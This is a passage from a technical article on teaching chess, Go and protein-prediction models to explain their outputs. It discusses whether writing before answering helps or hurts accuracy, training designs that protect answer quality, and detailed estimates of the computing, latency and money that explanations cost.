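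The study gives less support to the idea that a model could explain such moves in words, because the grandmasters learned from examples without anyone having to put the concept into words. Schut and colleagues also discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn, so their result doesn't apply to AlphaZero's most difficult ideas. Some moves may have a reason that people can learn from twenty positions but not from one paragraph, which fits David Wu's doubts about move 37.

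For moves like these, a model that must always give a short reason can play a weaker move or produce a made-up explanation. Developers could avoid both problems by also accepting a response that gives the move, one or two lines of play, and a statement that the model has no short reason for it.

### When writing first improves the answer

Explaining can also help a model find the answer when the text comes first, as it did for LoGos. LoGos has no Go engine to consult while it plays, so it can work through a sequence of moves step by step only in its text.

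A July 2026 chess study, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, gives a more mixed picture. Shen, Li and colleagues trained small language models, with 5 million to 1 billion weights, on the moves of human games, then trained them further on chess puzzles. Some models learned to give the solution directly, while others learned to write out several possible continuations first, using only moves and no words.

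With one attempt per puzzle, the models that answered directly solved more puzzles at every size than those that had learned to write continuations. Among the larger models, those that wrote continuations solved more when given 16 attempts, especially on harder puzzles. Writing seems to have led these models to produce a wider range of good moves without making them better at picking the right one.

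Shen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poorer first attempts. The first is that the models also had to guess the opponent's replies, and they did better when the researchers replaced these guesses with the actual replies. The second is that every token counted equally in training, so the long continuations left the solution with a small share of the total loss, which means λ in the earlier formula was too high.

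Reinforcement learning then made the models that wrote continuations much better on the first attempt. They mentioned the correct move more often and more often chose the best of the moves they had considered, though they still struggled with lines of more than five moves. But Shen and colleagues didn't apply reinforcement learning to a direct-answer version, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement was due to writing continuations.

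These texts are calculations, the kind of text most likely to help, rather than explanations for a reader. The protein results are worse, since RumiFold predicted functions less accurately when it wrote down its evidence first.

Lu and colleagues also tested BioReason-Pro, a language model that reads a specialised model's predictions about a protein's function and then reasons about them. The predictions alone scored 0.662 out of 1. After BioReason-Pro's reasoning, the score was 0.655, and an earlier version without reinforcement learning scored 0.622. The reasoning did not improve on the specialised model's accuracy, and in the earlier version it clearly reduced it.

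The difference may be that writing helps a model when it has no better way to reach an answer. LoGos needs its text to compare moves, whereas BioReason-Pro starts with an answer from a good specialist model and can easily make that answer worse by writing.

### Designs that protect the answer

The surest way to avoid a loss of strength is to freeze an expert model such as Leela, play its move, and train a separate language model to explain it. The explanation loss then never changes the weights that choose the move, which avoids both conflicting gradients and forgetting. A reward for clear explanations can't affect the move either.

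If the model detects, while writing, that Leela's move allows a fork, it can report the problem but can no longer change the move. Because another network made the decision, the model's text is commentary unless developers train it on measurements of what influenced Leela. Verbalization debt remains, but it now reduces the quality of the explanation instead of the strength of the play.

Other designs keep more of the connection between text and answer:

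| Design | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the move with the original weights, then switch on added weights to write the text | The model plays exactly as before | The model that writes is slightly different from the one that chose |
| Train added weights for both tasks, as in RumiFold | Developers can restore the original model at any time | The answer can still get worse while the added weights are in use |
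| Keep practising the old task during training | Most of the old skill | Part of the training time, with no guarantee |
| Let the text suggest another move, but play it only if an engine's search prefers it | The expert's strength, as far as the search is reliable | Moves that the text gets right and the engine misjudges |

Developers who want to train one set of weights for both tasks can also remove the conflict from each step. They replace g_e with

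g_e − (g_a·g_e / |g_a|²) · g_a

whenever g_a·g_e is negative. In the earlier example this adds half of g_a to g_e, which makes their product zero, and the answer loss falls at its full rate of η whatever the value of λ. The explanation improves more slowly, because the model no longer makes the part of each change that would have hurt its play. The calculation holds only for small steps, so developers would still have to test the model's strength as training goes on.

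## What explaining costs in time and computing

An explanation takes time and costs money to compute, even if it doesn't make the answer worse. A chess network produces all its output in a single pass through its weights. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design behind the Leela network that QUEEN uses. The network processes the board's 64 squares together, then scores all 4,096 pairs of starting and destination squares.

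A language model needs each token before it can compute the next, so a 500-token explanation takes 500 passes, one after another. Extra processors don't let the model start on the last sentence before it has written the first. This is less of a problem when training on existing text, because the model already has the whole text and can process all its tokens together. Reinforcement learning has the same problem because the model has to write its own responses.

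### Counting operations

A common rule of thumb allows two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, per weight for each token:

operations ≈ 2 × weights × tokens

Running Leela once, with 240 million weights and 64 squares, takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations. QUEEN's language model and its connection to Leela together have about 3.5 billion weights. Writing a 500-token explanation takes about 3.5 × 10¹² operations, or 114 times as many as running Leela once.

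The length of 500 tokens is an assumption. The real figure may well be higher, because the sample output Bhaskar and colleagues published runs to nearly 500 words, and text usually has more tokens than words. They trained QUEEN on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. Models that reason at length before answering can write far more, and *ChessQA* (2025), a chess test for language models, allowed them about 32,000 tokens per question. The table applies the formula to a model of QUEEN's size.

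| Text | Tokens | Operations | Equivalent Leela passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move only | 4 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 0.9 |
| Short comment | 100 | 7 × 10¹¹ | 23 |
| Assumed explanation | 500 | 3.5 × 10¹² | 114 |
| QUEEN's training limit | 2,048 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 467 |
| *ChessQA*'s limit for reasoning models | 32,000 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 7,300 |

A language model that only names a move uses about as much computation as Leela, so nearly all the extra computation comes from the length of the text.

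The estimate leaves out the computation for reading the prompt and comparing each new token with earlier ones. It also counts the connection's full computation for every token, although the information from Leela's 64 squares needs preparing only once per position. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty about length.

### From operations to seconds

A bigger problem is that the number of operations doesn't directly determine the time. To generate each token, the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory, and with a single user this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. At two bytes per weight, QUEEN's 3.5 billion weights take up 7 gigabytes. A chip that reads 2,000 gigabytes per second would need at least 3.5 milliseconds per token, or 1.75 seconds for 500 tokens.

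Leela's weights are about half a gigabyte, and the chip reads them once for all 64 squares, in about a quarter of a millisecond. On these figures, generating the text takes about 7,000 times as long as the Leela pass, though it needs only 114 times as many operations. Real programs have other delays, which these figures leave out.

A company that serves many users at once can use each reading of the weights for all of them. This makes explanations cheaper, but no user gets their text sooner.

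### What search could do with the same computing

The computing for a 500-token explanation would pay for about 114 more passes through Leela, enough to evaluate 114 positions in a search.

Bhaskar and colleagues evaluated QUEEN against Stockfish at several search budgets, which gives some idea of how much extra search can improve play. Stockfish was rated 1978 with 10 nodes per move (roughly, positions examined), 2085 with 100, 2597 with 1,000, and 2838 with 3,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 nodes added 512 points.

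Leela wouldn't necessarily gain as much from more search as Stockfish, which uses a fast evaluator and needs to examine many positions to play well. Leela is already near-superhuman without any search. But more search would probably help Leela at least a little, whereas QUEEN, which generates a lot of text, is weaker than Leela alone. At present, generating text is an inefficient way to choose moves, and the main reason to do it is to give people something they want to read.

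Search and explanation overlap, though. A longer search usually gives a more reliable principal variation, and a strong player may learn more from that than from prose. QUEEN's analyses also examine later moves, as a search does, covering 30 moves on average, counting both sides. At 500 tokens per analysis, each of those moves takes nearly four times as much computing as a Leela pass. QUEEN also has Leela's internal states only for the current position, not for the later ones it writes about.

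### When the wait matters

How long a player waits for a move depends on how much the model writes first:

delay ≈ tokens before the move × time per token

An explanation-first model can't give its move until it has written the whole explanation, which takes 1.75 seconds in the example. An answer-first or parallel model can give the move within milliseconds, and the user can decide whether to wait for the explanation or ask for one at all.

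QUEEN's sample falls in between, because its move first appears about a fifth of the way through. A program could play the move as soon as it appears, but it would then miss any correction later in the analysis.

In a blitz game with three minutes per player, 40 moves at 1.75 seconds each would use 70 seconds, more than a third of the clock. At 2,048 tokens per move, the model would run out of time around move 25. QUEEN's estimated rating doesn't reflect this, because Bhaskar and colleagues limited its engine opponents by nodes, not by time. The player couldn't keep up with the text either, since QUEEN's sample takes about two minutes to read at 240 words per minute.

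Large reasoning models can be much slower. In a preliminary test for *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of how language models evaluate chess positions, the reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast wrote 33,107 tokens of reasoning before a 123-token answer. Finishing within the study's 120-second limit would have required writing about 277 tokens per second. The researchers used the non-reasoning version instead to keep cost and waiting time comparable across models. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), a test in which language models play whole games, more reasoning improved play, but OpenAI's models timed out more often at higher reasoning effort.

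A wait of a minute or two for a whole game hardly matters to someone reviewing it afterwards, so developers of an analysis tool can choose whichever order gives the best moves or the most faithful text.

For proteins, the wait depends on the design. Liu and colleagues have not measured Calpha's response time or peak memory use. We can still roughly estimate the number of operations for a protein of 300 amino acids if we treat each amino acid as one token and assume that Calpha's structure head applies all its weights to each token at each of the 200 steps.

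| System | Predicting the structure | Writing 500 tokens | Text as a share of the structure's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calpha | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10¹² | About 3% |
| RumiFold | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 8.7 × 10¹² | About 60% |

Writing the text would probably take up a larger share of the time than these shares of the computing suggest, especially for RumiFold, which folds the protein in two passes but needs 500 to write the text. The text doesn't delay the structure, however, because RumiFold finishes the structure before it starts writing. A biologist who plans to spend weeks testing a structure in the laboratory can also wait a few seconds for an explanation.

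### What developers have paid

Bhaskar and colleagues paid $652.35 for GPT-5.6-Sol to analyze 15,000 positions at low reasoning effort. They used the analyses to start QUEEN's training in writing explanations. Each analysis cost 4.3 cents, or 7.6 cents for each of the 8,602 they kept. When GPT-5.6-Sol played against engines at high effort, with the same prompt, a game often cost more than $15. If it made 40 moves per game, that is about 37 cents per move, almost nine times the cost of a low-effort analysis.

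Each of QUEEN's seven later training rounds needed about 1.6 million analyses, four for each starting position, or 11 million in all without counting repeats. Generating them with GPT-5.6-Sol, at 4.3 cents each, would have cost almost $490,000. This is a strong reason to have a small model write its own training texts.

Other developers report how much computing time they used. The last column is the number of hours multiplied by the number of chips, without adjusting for differences in chip speed.

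| Work | Stated time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Calpha's second training stage | About 11 hours on eight H200s | 88 |
| Final chess runs by Dionisopoulos and colleagues | About 500 H100 hours | 500 |
| RumiFold's final training, for each task | About ten days on four H100s | 960 |
| RumiFold's first three stages | About three weeks on eight A100s | 4,032 |

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, these jobs would cost about $180 to $8,000, which a university laboratory could afford. The figures cover only the final or listed runs. They leave out failed experiments, salaries and the cost of training the original language models and protein encoders. Calpha's figure also leaves out its first stage, which trained far more weights.

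None of these figures covers only the time or computing spent on learning to explain. Lu and colleagues, for example, spent the three weeks teaching RumiFold both to fold proteins and to answer questions about them.

The chess runs better illustrate why teaching a model to write takes so much computing. During reinforcement learning, each final model wrote eight responses of up to 3,000 tokens to each of 16,384 tasks. That is at most 393 million tokens, compared with the 60 or 120 million tokens of examples each model had trained on before.

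Training on bare moves saves less computing than it seems to. Dionisopoulos and colleagues point out that each example gives the model only about four tokens to learn from, but the model still has to process the whole board, which can make training very slow. A line of best play gives the model several moves to learn from each time it processes a board.

### Making explanations cheaper

The simplest saving comes from writing shorter explanations. Shortening one from 500 tokens to 100 cuts the time and computing needed to write it by four-fifths. But about a third of QUEEN's sample discusses two moves it rejects, and a short version would probably drop that discussion first. A reader would then learn what the chosen move does but not why it is better than the others.

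If the text comes before the move, shortening it can also weaken the model's play, because it has less room to calculate. However, the model that Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained mainly on single moves became stronger without writing longer responses, although its text stopped matching its moves. If a model reasons at length before it answers, as Grok did, shortening only the final answer saves almost no time or computing.

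*LLM CHESS* tested whether several short analyses could replace a long one. Three copies of OpenAI's o4-mini each proposed an answer at low reasoning effort, and another copy combined them at medium effort. Because the first three can run at the same time, this adds more to the computing than to the wait. The result was slightly better than o4-mini alone at medium effort, and using five copies didn't improve it further. Raising a single model's reasoning effort, which lengthens the wait, helped more in this test.

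Putting the board and the legal moves in the prompt worked better. In the standard version of *LLM CHESS*, models have to ask for both before they play. Including them raised o4-mini's score over 30 games against an opponent that moved at random from 73.3 to 96.7 out of 100. It also removes several requests per move.

Another way to save is to explain only some moves. If C_move is the cost of choosing a move, C_text the cost of explaining it, and f the share of moves that the model explains, the average cost per move is

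C_move + f · C_text

If Leela chooses the moves and QUEEN's language model explains one in ten, the average per move is about 3.8 × 10¹¹ operations, equal to 12 Leela passes, instead of 115 if it explained every move. This works only if the model can choose a move without the text. A model that normally writes its explanation before choosing a move chooses in a different way when it skips the text, and may play worse.

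Developers also need a rule for choosing which moves to explain. In the template version of QUEEN's training data, Bhaskar and colleagues added remarks about tactical patterns only when the best move beat the second best by at least five percentage points in expected win rate. A program could use the same threshold. It would select many forks and checkmates but skip quiet moves with close alternatives. It might also skip AlphaGo's Move 37, the move people most wanted explained, since David Wu thinks AlphaGo had other options that were about equally good.

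Generating explanations only when users ask for them avoids paying for ones nobody reads. This would matter most for large collections such as the database of 200 million AlphaFold predictions. Even at 4.3 cents each, explaining all of them would cost about $8.6 million, and users might never read most of the explanations.

A model that explains on request has to save its internal states or recompute them. For Leela without search, recomputing them takes one more pass. For an engine that searched thousands of positions, the developer would have to store the search tree or repeat the search, which may not give identical results. If the developer has updated the model since the decision, the explanation will describe how the new version evaluates the position, not how the old one chose its move.

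Developers can also distil search into the model. Monroe and colleagues did this for Leela by training their engine networks to predict how a search had divided its effort among the possible moves, so one pass captures some of what the search found. QUEEN's seven rounds did the same with text. Before a round, comparing three moves took four analyses by QUEEN and a merge by a much larger language model. Afterwards, QUEEN writes a similar comparison in one go, with less than a quarter of the computing.

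The rounds needed about 11 million analyses, and each later use saves three analyses and a merge, so QUEEN would have to explain several million positions before the savings matched the computing used in the rounds. That number is realistic for a popular chess site but not for a research project.

Distillation also weakens the link between the text and an actual search. When the distilled model writes that "the alternative e4 is inferior", it may have compared the moves internally, or it may only have learned that such sentences usually follow a move like Qc2. A user who doubts the sentence can have the model analyse both moves separately again, but this takes as much time and computing as the original procedure.
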